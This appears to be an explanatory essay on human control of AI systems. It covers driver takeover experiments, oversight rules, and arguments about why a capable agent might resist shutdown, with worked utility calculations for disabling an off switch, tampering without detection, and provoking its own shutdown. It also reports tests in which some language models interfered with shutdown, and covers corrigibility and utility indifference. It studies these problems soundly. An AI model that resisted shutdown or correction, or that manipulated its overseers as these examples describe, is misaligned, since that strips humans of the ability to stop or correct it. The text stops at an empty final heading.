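*Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving* reports a typical experiment. The researchers compared young and elderly drivers in a simulator, each with and without a side task. The car drove itself, but the driver had to take over when asked. It travelled at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) behind another car, which changed lanes and revealed a stationary truck. When the car was 100 metres from the truck, a voice told the driver to switch to manual driving. The driver then had to steer into the right-hand lane, where there was a moving car every 50 metres.

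At 25 metres per second, the car covers 100 metres in 4 seconds. An abrupt lane change takes perhaps 2 seconds, which leaves the driver 2 seconds to look up, understand what is happening, take hold of the wheel and find a gap.

Braking doesn't give him much longer. If hard braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{25^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 45 \text{ metres}$$

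He therefore has to be braking hard within the first 55 metres, which take 2.2 seconds to cover. Gentle braking would give him more time to think but make the lane change harder, since the cars in the other lane would start to overtake him.

Drivers often need longer than this when nothing is urgent. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took over control without any emergency. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, typically about four and a half if they had been watching the road and about six if they had been reading. A driver travelling at 25 metres per second covers 112 metres in four and a half seconds, so he would have hit the truck before taking control.

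The comparison is a little unfair, because people react faster when they can see a truck in front of them. But the spread in reaction times matters more than the typical time, because a carmaker can't choose its customers, and a time limit that suits the average driver is too short for a large share of them.

One remedy is an earlier warning. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, another simulator study, researchers let some drivers sleep in a seat that reclined to 45 degrees. When the driver was needed, the system raised the seat, sounded a warning and allowed 30 seconds for a response. If the driver didn't respond in time, an alarm sounded and the car stopped.

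At the speed in the truck experiment, a car travels 750 metres in 30 seconds. That is enough warning for a motorway exit, which the car can find on a map, but it wouldn't have helped with the truck, which was hidden behind another car until the last moment. For sudden hazards, the car has to be able to avoid a crash by itself, and then it matters much less whether the driver responds. The choice is much like the one with the ship's gun. A car that stops when the driver does nothing is clearly a better design than one that hits a truck, even if both drivers are equally slow.

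### Dividing the work

The short-term passage ends with two aims: to identify when control should pass to a person, and to apply human judgment "efficiently to the highest-value decisions". These can conflict, because a machine that hands over control whenever it is unsure will often waste a person's time on decisions that hardly matter.

Let $p$ be the chance that the machine's choice is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is, $c$ the chance that a person would correct the mistake, and $t$ the minutes this takes. The expected benefit of each minute of the person's attention is

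$$V = \frac{c\,p\,L}{t}$$

An operator might help automated taxis remotely. Suppose two taxis request help at the same moment, each request would take one minute, and the operator corrects 90% of mistakes. The first taxi is stuck behind a van. There is a 30% chance that its plan for getting past is wrong, which would cost \$20 in delays, so a minute of help is worth $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 20 = \$5.40$. The second taxi's software estimates a 98% probability that a man waving in the road is not a police officer. A mistake would cost \$10,000, so a minute of help is worth $0.9 \times 0.02 \times 10{,}000 = \$180$. The operator should help the second taxi first, even though it is much less likely to be wrong.

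The weakness is that $p$ is usually the machine's own estimate. If the second taxi estimates the chance of a mistake as one in ten thousand, the same calculation gives 90 cents, and the operator helps with the van. Good methods for dividing work therefore depend on machines that can detect when they are likely to be wrong, and a person would help most in exactly the cases where they can't.

Tsamados (2024) extended the idea of a team to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and pointed out that existing work on human control had dealt with other kinds of AI, such as rule-based systems. In the proposed approach, control includes working with the machine as well as supervising it. Because foundation models can converse, an operator could ask the taxi why it did not classify the man as a police officer. This would be an improvement on a warning light, but a fluent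 answer could also lead the operator to trust a bad decision.

### What the passage takes for granted

In all of this work, the machine does nothing to prevent the handover. The simulated cars signal the driver to take over, and one of them also sits him upright. Nothing in a ship's gun would lead it to hide a target from the officer who might veto the shot. Handovers fail because people are slow, bored, badly informed or asleep, because radio links break, or because events move too fast.

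"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" doesn't state this assumption, but it is fair for the short-term systems the paper discussed in 2015. It also explains why so much of the research consists of timing people and redesigning displays. None of that research would help much with a system that acts to keep people from intervening.

### The weapons talks and Article 14 in 2026

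The May 2014 talks that UNIDIR describes took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Many states there welcomed meaningful human control as a basis for discussion. A formal group of government experts first met in 2017, and in 2023 the convention's members asked it to draft elements of a possible agreement for a review conference planned for November 2026. The talks had not produced a treaty by early October 2026. They work by consensus, so any state can block a result. A 2025 draft from the group called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American and British terms and leaves out "meaningful".

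The European Union has gone further for civilian systems. Article 14 of its AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or similar control. This mostly describes a human on the loop. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

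The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it shortly before then. According to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 14 does not directly cover either example from 2015. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes and leaves cars to separate vehicle-approval rules, whose drafters must take the oversight requirements into account.

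## Control in the long term: why a system might resist being switched off

In the long-term part of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark consider machines that might resist human control, unlike an automated car, which does nothing to stop a driver from taking the wheel. They report an argument that very general and capable systems working on a task by themselves will often have reasons to avoid being shut down or changed, and to gather resources and rearrange their surroundings. According to the argument, these effects make human control harder to maintain.

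"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" introduces both the general claim and the claim about resources with "it has been argued". It states the shutdown argument without that qualifier, apparently accepting it.

### The argument step by step

The shutdown argument takes up only two sentences. With the missing steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. A system selects the actions that best allow it to complete a given task.
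2. If people deactivate the system, repurpose it or significantly alter how it makes decisions, it is less likely to complete the task.
3. Avoiding these changes is therefore a subgoal, something that helps with the task.
4. People will sometimes want to make such changes.
5. The system can predict this, and some action open to it would make the changes less likely.
6. That action costs less, measured by the task, than it gains.
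7. The system "would rationally avoid these changes".

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" leaves out steps 5 and 6, the claims that the system can interfere with its off switch and that doing so is worth the effort. Most of the later disagreement is about these two steps.

"Rationally" here only means maximizing expected utility, whatever the utility function is. The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and picks it up again is rational in this sense.

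### Where the argument comes from

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cite four works for the general claim that control gets harder: a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, a 2012 paper and a 2014 book by Bostrom, and Murray Shanahan's book *The Technological Singularity*, which wasn't out yet. For the shutdown argument, they cite only Omohundro's paper and Bostrom's 2012 paper.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, argued that systems able to improve themselves will converge on the kind of agent found in economics textbooks, and that such agents have four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In the accompanying talk, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he described a chess program whose utility is the number of games it wins. The program can't win games while it is off, so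 it will act to stay on, even if the programmer never considered this possibility. Omohundro (2008) made the same claim about a chess-playing robot, but only if it was built "without special precautions".

How strongly the chess program resists being switched off should depend on how many more games it could expect to win. Omohundro overstated the argument in his talk when he said that an agent gives the lowest possible utility to any outcome in which it "dies", and will therefore do almost anything to avoid one. If the program has won 100 games by the time someone shuts it off, that outcome has a utility of 100, which is higher than if it had never won a game.

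Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made the case more carefully. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually help achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival for its own sake. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that filing a tax return helps people with many of their goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

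Bostrom also covered the other two changes in the argument, repurposing a system and altering its decisions. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to keep people from changing them. He called this "goal-content integrity" and considered it in some ways more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself can still pursue its present goals after one copy shuts down, but not after every copy is given a new goal.

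This resistance depends on the agent judging a change by its current goals. If a family plans to turn its robot vacuum cleaner into a mop, a robot that judges the plan by its current goal predicts a wet, dusty floor and has a reason to resist. If it judged the plan by the goal it would have afterwards, it would have no reason to resist, but it might have a reason to give itself a goal that is very easy to satisfy.

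Agents tend to resist changes to their goals, but Bostrom listed several exceptions that apply even to ideal agents. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise credible to others, because others have preferences about its goals, because it has a goal about what kind of agent to be, or because storing part of its utility function takes more resources than that part is worth.

Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, makes much the same argument. In a summary for the IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher John Danaher described self-preservation and goal-content integrity as the first two of his "good tricks", subgoals that are useful for many goals in many environments.

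### Keeping options open

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* adds in parentheses that "seeking unconstrained situations is sometimes a useful heuristic". It cites *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), in which the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed that a kind of force towards greater future variety could produce tool use and cooperation in simple physical systems. Hewitt (2013) described one of their simulations in *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces*. In it, a pendulum hangs from a sliding pivot, and the force swings it up and balances it upside down because a greater variety of movements is possible from there.

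This is only loosely related to the shutdown argument, because that argument starts with a task and derives a reason to keep options open, and the pendulum has no task. Inside Science reported that the two researchers suggested intelligence arises from an impulse to seize control of future events. This reverses the usual science-fiction order, in which machines become intelligent first and then take over.

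The word "sometimes" also matters, because finishing a task usually means giving up options. A vacuum cleaner has the most options with a full battery, but it has to drain the battery to clean the floor.

### When disabling the switch is worthwhile

Steps 5 and 6 are easier to examine with numbers. Let $V$ be the utility the system gets if it finishes its task, $S$ its utility if people stop it first, and $p$ the chance that they stop it. If the system leaves its off switch alone, its expected utility is $(1-p)V + pS$. Suppose it can also disable the switch, which always works but costs $c$. Its utility is then $V - c$. Disabling the switch is better when

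$$V - c > (1-p)V + pS$$

which simplifies to

$$c < p(V - S)$$

The right-hand side is what the system expects to lose by leaving the switch alone.

Suppose a much more capable vacuum cleaner gets 10 points for cleaning the whole apartment and nothing if the family stops it, which has a 30% chance of happening. Disabling the switch takes a little time, so one corner stays dirty and the robot loses 1 point. Its expected score is $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$ points if it leaves the switch alone and $10 - 1 = 9$ if it disables it. The robot therefore disables the switch, and would do so as long as this lost it fewer than 3 points.

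Small changes can reverse the result. In each of these cases, finishing is worth 10 points:

| Case | $p$ | $S$ | $c$ | Leave the switch | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 7 | **9** |
| The family rarely stops the robot | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | **9.5** | 9 |
| The robot gets 8 points for the part it has already cleaned | 0.3 | 8 | 1 | **9.4** | 9 |
| The switch is hard to disable | 0.3 | 0 | 4 | **7** | 6 |
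| Disabling the switch is free | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 9.99 | **10** |

The inequality also explains why "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" refers to *significantly* altering a system's decisions. If the family only wants the robot to skip one of four equally valuable rooms, then $S$ is 7.5, and the expected loss is $0.3 \times 2.5 = 0.75$ points. The robot would lose more by disabling the switch, so it accepts the change.

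A more realistic version would allow for the attempt to fail. Let $r$ be the chance that the family notices the robot tampering with the switch and stops it for that reason, and suppose the robot is otherwise safe from interruption. Tampering is then worthwhile only if

$$c < (p - r)(V - S)$$

If $r$ is 40%, tampering is a bad idea even when $c = 0$, because it makes a shutdown more likely. If $r$ is 10%, the right-hand side is 2, so the robot tampers with the switch when $c = 1$. A more capable system can presumably lower both $r$ and $c$, so a utility function that is harmless in a weak machine could be dangerous in a strong one. This is probably the best reason to treat the problem as a long-term one.

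### Resources and stabilization

The resource argument has the same form. An agent can usually do its task better with more resources, whatever the task is, so it has a reason to acquire them. Omohundro reduced these resources to space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). His chess machine has a reason to build a spaceship, because most of the matter and energy are in space. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark give a more modest list: information about the environment, safety from disruption, and freedom of action. They call these resources "fungible", a slightly strange word, since a machine can't exchange its freedom of action for electricity as it could money.

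A system that disables its off switch makes itself safer from disruption. This connects the argument to the last one, since one could also describe resistance to shutdown as a kind of resource acquisition.

The authors then bring in a more general idea from *The stabilization of environments* (1995), by Kristian Hammond and his co-authors. "Stabilization" covers cases in which, because of what an agent does, "the environment comes to be better fitted to the agent as time goes on". In *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* (1991), Hammond and Converse had noted that most research treated regularities in the world as something for an agent to discover. An agent that stays in one place for a long time can also create and maintain them.

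People constantly arrange their surroundings to make later tasks easier. Someone who always hangs her keys by the door doesn't have to search for them. A robot vacuum that pushed the chairs into the same positions every day could always follow the same route. This is mostly good engineering, and Hammond and Converse treated it that way because it makes planning easier.

The priorities document raises a concern about "radical stabilization" but does not define the term. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner could make an apartment very predictable by keeping the family out of it. This differs from tidying the chairs partly in degree and partly in whose convenience counts, since the robot is arranging someone else's home, unlike a person who arranges her own to suit herself.

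Neither subgoal is always the best strategy, and *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* calls for research on when each one is. It suggests studying goals limited in scope and the effects of large discount rates, and experimenting on simple systems that display these subgoals.

### Domestic goals

The obvious remedy is a smaller goal. If a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible would use all the steel it can get, perhaps one that makes 32 would use very little. Such goals are called "domestic", a term from Bostrom's 2014 book. Omohundro had also suggested goals with built-in limits on resource use, though he expected systems to remain under pressure to increase their resources whenever they could.

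Bostrom used the example of 32 paperclips to show how such a goal can fail. After the machine has made 32 paperclips, there is still some chance that it has miscounted or that one is defective. Each check lowers this chance. If checking has no downside, the machine has a reason to keep checking indefinitely and to acquire more resources to do so.

Suppose success is worth 10 points and the chance of a mistake starts at 2%. If each check halves the chance that a mistake remains, the $n$th check is worth

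$$10 \times \frac{0.02}{2^n} = \frac{0.2}{2^n}$$

The first check adds 0.1 points and the tenth adds about 0.0002. That is still more than zero, so a machine whose only goal is its 32 paperclips runs the tenth check, and the hundredth. If each check also subtracts 0.002 points, the machine stops after the sixth, because the seventh would add less than 0.0016.

So the machine stops because of the small penalty on effort, not because of the limit on the number of paperclips. A designer who wants a truly domestic goal has to limit what the machine does to the world as well as what it is supposed to achieve. Setting the penalty is difficult because the designer has to decide which effects count. If it only covers electricity, for example, the machine can still borrow all of the neighbours' scales.

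### Discounting the future

An agent that cares much more about today than about next year has less reason to prepare for next year. Economists represent this preference with a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies utility it will receive in $t$ years by $\delta^t$, so a smaller $\delta$ means it gives the future less weight.

Suppose a machine can work on its task this year and score 10 points, or spend the year building more computers and score 20 points next year. With a discount factor of $\delta = 0.9$, the later points are worth $0.9 \times 20 = 18$ now, so the machine gathers resources first. With $\delta = 0.4$, they are worth only 8, so it starts on the task straight away. Gathering resources is worthwhile here only if $\delta$ is above 0.5.

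Bostrom agreed that a very high discount rate would discourage investment, but he showed that discounting may not stop an agent from expanding indefinitely, because the agent discounts future costs as well as future benefits. Suppose that sending a probe always costs 1 point and brings in 3 points a year later. With $\delta = 0.4$, the benefit is worth 1.2 points at the time of launch, so the probe is worth sending. A launch 50 years from now hardly matters to the agent today, but discounting shrinks its cost and its benefit by the same factor, so sending the probe is still better than not sending it.

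Heavy discounting therefore rules out slow investments but not quick ones, and it has a similar effect on disabling the off switch. Suppose the vacuum cleaner from the earlier example expects to finish in two years, and would lose 3 points on average by leaving the switch alone. With $\delta = 0.4$, this loss is worth $0.16 \times 3 = 0.48$ points today, less than the 1 point the robot would lose by disabling the switch. But if it can still disable the switch just before the family is likely to use it, it has a reason to wait and do so then.

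A machine that heavily discounts the future may also be no good at the jobs people want very capable machines to do, such as curing a disease or designing a power station, because those jobs take years.

### What kind of system the argument needs

The first step describes a system that compares actions by how well they complete a task. Many systems don't do this. A thermostat has something like a goal, but it has only two actions and doesn't predict anything. An ordinary chess program plans, but only over positions on the board, so its plans can't include the person who might shut it down. To resist being switched off, Omohundro's chess program would need a much broader model of the world that includes itself and its off switch, and some way of acting outside the game.

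Omohundro argued that systems might end up as planners with consistent goals because a self-improving system would find and remove inconsistencies in its preferences. He gave the example of a person who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who therefore keeps driving in a circle and wasting petrol. He contrasted self-improving systems with a bird that attacked its reflection in his car bumper for a month because evolution had not prepared it for bumpers.

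Bostrom was less convinced by arguments of this kind. He pointed out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses money only if somebody clever offers it the right series of bets. An agent that doesn't expect to meet such a person, or that never bets, may save effort by staying inconsistent. So any pressure towards the economists' ideal agent could be fairly weak.

The incentive to resist being switched off also depends on the system's goal staying fixed while it plans. If the system is unsure what people want from it, someone trying to switch it off can give it a reason to stop. Several of the designs for removing the incentive start from this uncertainty.

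A system that doesn't plan could also resist shutdown, because it learned the behaviour from examples or because training happened to reward it. In that case, the instrumental argument wouldn't explain the behaviour, and facts about utility functions wouldn't help much in predicting when it occurs.

### LeCun and Russell in 2019

On 26 September 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in *Scientific American*. They argued that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate, since machines never had to evolve a survival instinct. LeCun linked to the article on Facebook, and Russell objected in the comments. LeCun and Russell had both signed the open letter, as had Francesca Rossi, who joined the discussion along with Richard Mallah and Yoshua Bengio. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between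 LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

Russell gave the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Pressing the button is part of the optimal solution, however small the chance of interruption. The example includes no emotions or survival instinct, and Russell called the result "a simple mathematical observation".

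He was right about this, but he assumed that the button was free and perfectly reliable. In the notation above, $c$ and $r$ are then both zero, so any positive $p$ is enough.

Zador attacked this assumption. He argued that if the robot isn't all-powerful, attacking people is risky, because they will retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. If it is all-powerful, it has many other options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid. This seems like a good answer to the point about an all-powerful robot, but it does little to address the risks a weaker robot would face. Those risks matter, and Russell's example doesn't show how large they would be in practice.

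LeCun made several points:

- The robot no longer has a reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.
- Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- They would also need a way to add new terms to the objective when something unexpected goes wrong.
- Even a very intelligent machine is physically vulnerable.
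- A second machine built only to stop the first would win, if it had similar computing resources.

The point about delivered coffee is correct for a simple enough task. Once the task is finished, $V$ and $S$ are equal, so the robot has no reason to resist being switched off. But people may well want to stop the robot while it is still on its way, and Bostrom's paperclip machine always assigns some probability to not having finished.

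The point about adding new terms is weaker because it assumes that people could change the system's objective. According to the 2015 argument, the system has a reason to avoid that change. LeCun compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build one. The comparison leaves out the concern that a system could become harder to stop as it gets better at achieving its objective, which doesn't happen with a car's brakes.

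Rossi thought a coffee robot should also have guidelines and priorities, so that it understands coffee is not worth a human life. Mallah replied that there are too many such caveats to add one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

Much of the rest was about Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof that competent people do put the wrong objective into powerful systems. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of people noticing bad side effects and correcting them.

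Both readings are fair, since the company did choose a bad objective and did replace it. But the software that ranked posts could neither predict that engineers would change its objective nor interfere with them. The example is therefore considerable evidence about how often people specify the wrong goal, but it tells us very little about whether a capable planner would let them correct it.

By the end, the two sides were closer in their views than their tone suggests. LeCun suggested they might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of an objective, so people must be able to update it. He thought they differed over the risk of accidentally building a powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could modify. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, while Russell was not, given what was at stake.

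The basic inference still mostly holds. LeCun's main objection was that sensible engineers would never build a system it applies to, which is a claim about engineers and companies that a toy decision problem can't settle.

Alexander Turner, who studied the question mathematically, was rather unhappy with the discussion. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he wrote that he often agreed with Russell and Bengio and that LeCun and Zador made some good points, but that the exchange might disorient a newcomer.

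### Formal results and their critics

Russell had shown that resisting shutdown is optimal in one invented situation, and Zador had described others in which it isn't. In 2021, Turner and several colleagues published theorems on the more useful question of how common each kind of situation is. Roughly, they proved that in decision problems with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open.

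Suppose that an agent can reach three outcomes if it stays on and only one if it shuts down. If the utilities of the four outcomes are assigned at random, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal in three cases out of four. If the agent can reach 99 outcomes by staying on and still only one by shutting down, staying on is optimal 99% of the time.

The main weakness is the assumption that goals are chosen at random. People choose goals for machines on purpose, and they can choose one for which shutting down is the best outcome. The result also depends on how one counts outcomes, since dividing "off" into many ways of being off would change the percentages. And the theorem concerns agents that act optimally, which no real system does in a complicated environment. Turner later warned against treating such theorems as predictions about trained systems.

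The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also considered agents with randomly selected desires in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow found that rational choice favours some kinds of action, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve the agent's present desires. The bias towards preserving desires supports the part of the 2015 argument about repurposing a system. But a bias only makes an agent more likely to preserve its desires, which is a weaker conclusion than "would rationally avoid these changes".

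The resource argument also has a formal version. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. The agent gets utility from the final state of each region, and resources allow it to take more actions. If the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, can extract resources there without any lasting loss, and needs those resources to get a better result elsewhere, then every optimal strategy interferes with that region.

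Their example is a universe made of bits. The agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible in one region. It can permanently destroy any bit to get one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to flip a bit from 0 to 1. Suppose that its region contains 0, 0, 0, and a second region, which doesn't affect its goal, contains 1, 0, 1. If the agent leaves the second region alone, it has to destroy one of its own bits to flip another, and ends up with a single 1. It therefore destroys all three bits in the second region, which gives it enough energy to flip all three in its own.

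Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that even an agent that cares a little about a region will interfere with it if the extra utility it gets elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there. In the example the gain is 2, so the agent would leave the second region alone only if it could lose at least 2 points there. Caring more may not help the people who live there either, because the agent would then rearrange the region to suit its own preferences, which might be very different from theirs.

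Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer several critics. Some had argued that powerful machines would cooperate with people because trade is profitable. In the model, the agent trades only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking what it wants. Others had argued that the universe has so many resources that machines would ignore the Earth. In the model, resources elsewhere aren't enough to protect the Earth, because an agent that can take resources from both places will do so unless collecting the Earth's would use up more than it gains.

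They also acknowledged the limits of their model. The agent finds the best possible strategy, which more or less assumes that it knows everything, and it stands outside the universe it acts on. They could represent its "death" only by adding a rule, which they considered rather ad hoc, that the agent loses all its useful actions if certain regions enter certain states. So their theorems are better evidence for the claim about resources than for the claim about off switches. They admitted that readers who already found Omohundro's argument obvious would find the theorems trivial.

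Critics of this work can reasonably say that a proof about ideal agents doesn't show what a trained system will do. There is now some direct evidence from trained systems. In tests since 2025, Palisade Research and others have found that some language models interfere with attempts to shut them down, though researchers disagree about how much of this behavior comes from pursuing a task and how much from ambiguous instructions.

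## Shutdown and corrigibility: what the cited work had shown

In *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark hope that designers can remove a system's incentive to resist shutdown. They call systems without this incentive corrigible and write that theoretical and practical work on them "appears tractable and useful". For example, they think it may be possible to find utility functions that give a system no reason to avoid being shut down or repurposed. They cite one paper for this idea, and three works by Bill Hibbard for a broader suggestion about theoretical frameworks.

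The paper is *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, where Dewey also worked. It supports "useful" much better than "tractable", because it reports a failed attempt to solve a small version of the problem. It was written for a workshop that opened on 25 January 2015, two days after the date on the earliest text of the priorities document. But the drafters could have known the result, because the abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), an announcement from October 2014, already describes even this simple problem as "wide-open".

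### What counts as corrigible

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. At a minimum, the system has to:

- tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers
- tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tell the programmers
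- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

In the priorities document, a corrigible system is one that does not try to avoid being deactivated, repurposed or significantly altered. This definition covers the first item on the list, except the part about helping. It arguably also covers deception meant to prevent a shutdown, but not deception for other purposes.

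Suppose a family presses the off switch on its robot vacuum cleaner, and the robot stops. The robot is corrigible by the shorter definition, even if it noticed a loose wire in the switch last week and ignored it, or built a second robot that has no switch and is still cleaning the kitchen. Of the definition's two omissions, leaving out successors is more serious for very capable systems, which might spread their work over many programs and machines. Shutting down the original would then achieve very little.

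The shorter definition is reasonable for half a sentence in a survey, but it makes the research look easier than it is. It is also broader in one respect than the mathematics behind it, because Soares and colleagues modelled only shutdown, which they considered a crude form of correction.

They also rejected the obvious remedy of penalizing bad behaviour, because an agent that loses points for deceiving its programmers still has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty doesn't cover. They compared such a penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted an agent that had no reason to search for loopholes.

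### How much a shutdown should be worth

Their model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written a utility function for normal work, $U_N$, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down, $U_S$. They need to combine these into one function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
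2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes $U_N$.

The simplest approach is to use $U_N$ as long as nobody presses the button, and to pay a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. In the earlier off-switch example, with 10 points for finishing and a 30% chance of being stopped, leaving the switch alone was worth 7 points to the robot, and disabling it for 1 point was worth 9. If a shutdown is worth 10 points, leaving the switch alone is worth

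$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 10 = 10$$

and disabling it is still worth 9, so the robot leaves it alone.

A shutdown reward that is too high also causes trouble. Suppose the robot gets 20 points for shutting down and 10 for staying on. It can knock over a vase, which raises the chance of a shutdown from 30% to 90%, but it loses 1 point for cleaning up if it stays on. Leaving the vase alone gives an expected $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 20 = 13$ points, while breaking it gives $0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times 20 = 18.9$. Soares and colleagues proved that when such manipulation is possible, some level of reward is always too low and some level too high. They also noted that an agent that can't reach its own shutdown button might do harm on purpose so that its programmers will press the button.

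In this example, any reward between about 6.7 and 10.2 points avoids both problems. The fewer points the robot loses by disabling the switch or annoying the family, the narrower this range gets. If it loses none for either, the reward has to be exactly 10.

A fixed reward also becomes wrong when the robot's expectations change. If the robot discovers an extra room and now expects 14 points for finishing, disabling the switch is worth 13 points and leaving it alone is worth $0.7 \times 14 + 0.3 \times 10 = 12.8$, so the robot disables the switch after all.

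### Utility indifference

The proposed solution is to recalculate the reward as the agent's prospects change. The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. This would not stop a very intelligent AI, because it could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong then considered what would happen if the AI were indifferent to the detonation.

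Soares and colleagues wrote their version as

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

where $a_1$ is the agent's action before it finds out which has happened, and

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a_1]$$

The first term of $f$ makes up for the normal work the agent can no longer do, so the agent gains nothing by preventing a shutdown. It also gains nothing by causing one, because the second term subtracts whatever it expects to get for shutting down. For example, if the robot expects 10 points from normal work and $U_S$ gives it 2 for parking out of the way before it stops, then $f = 10 - 2 = 8$, and a shutdown is worth 10 points. When the robot discovers the extra room, $f$ rises to 12 and the total to 14.

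After somebody presses the button, nothing the agent does can change $f$. It therefore does whatever is best according to $U_S$, which is to shut down. Before that, the expected value of each action is

$$E[U;\, a_1] = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a_1]$$

This means the agent plans exactly as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. It won't give up even a thousandth of a point to make a shutdown less likely or to make sure that a shutdown would work.

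### Why the agent lets its switch decay

Suppose the robot's button still registers a press, but the part that cuts power to the motor is wearing out. The robot loses 1 point of cleaning if it takes time to repair the part. The programmers have tried to keep the robot from neglecting the repair by setting $U_S$ to −100 if somebody presses the button and the motor keeps running.

| | Points if nobody presses | $U_S$ if somebody presses | Compensation $f$ | Total if somebody presses |
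|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the switch | 9 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Let it decay | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The robot lets the switch decay, because that is worth 10 points whatever the family does. The fine of 100 has no effect, since $f$ rises to offset it. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the saving and however large the fine. Their example is an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. It would not accept any delay to make the machines stop when somebody presses the button.

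A family could have the switch serviced. This works well for a vacuum cleaner, but less well as machines write more of their own software, because the people maintaining them may not know which parts still respond to the switch. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a reference site that covers AI alignment, lists three aims for the method. The first is that the AI should want to preserve the switch even if it can modify itself, which the 2015 formula does not achieve.

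The formula can also reward an agent for shutting itself down. Suppose $U_N$ is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5 points. But it can build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the formula gives this plan a value of 10. The coin still lands tails half the time, but when it does, the formula scores the agent as though it had landed heads.

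An agent like this would gamble on very unlikely outcomes and arrange to be shut down after any other result. If it couldn't press the shutdown button itself, it might commit to doing damage whenever it was unlucky, so that somebody would press it.

### The authors' verdict

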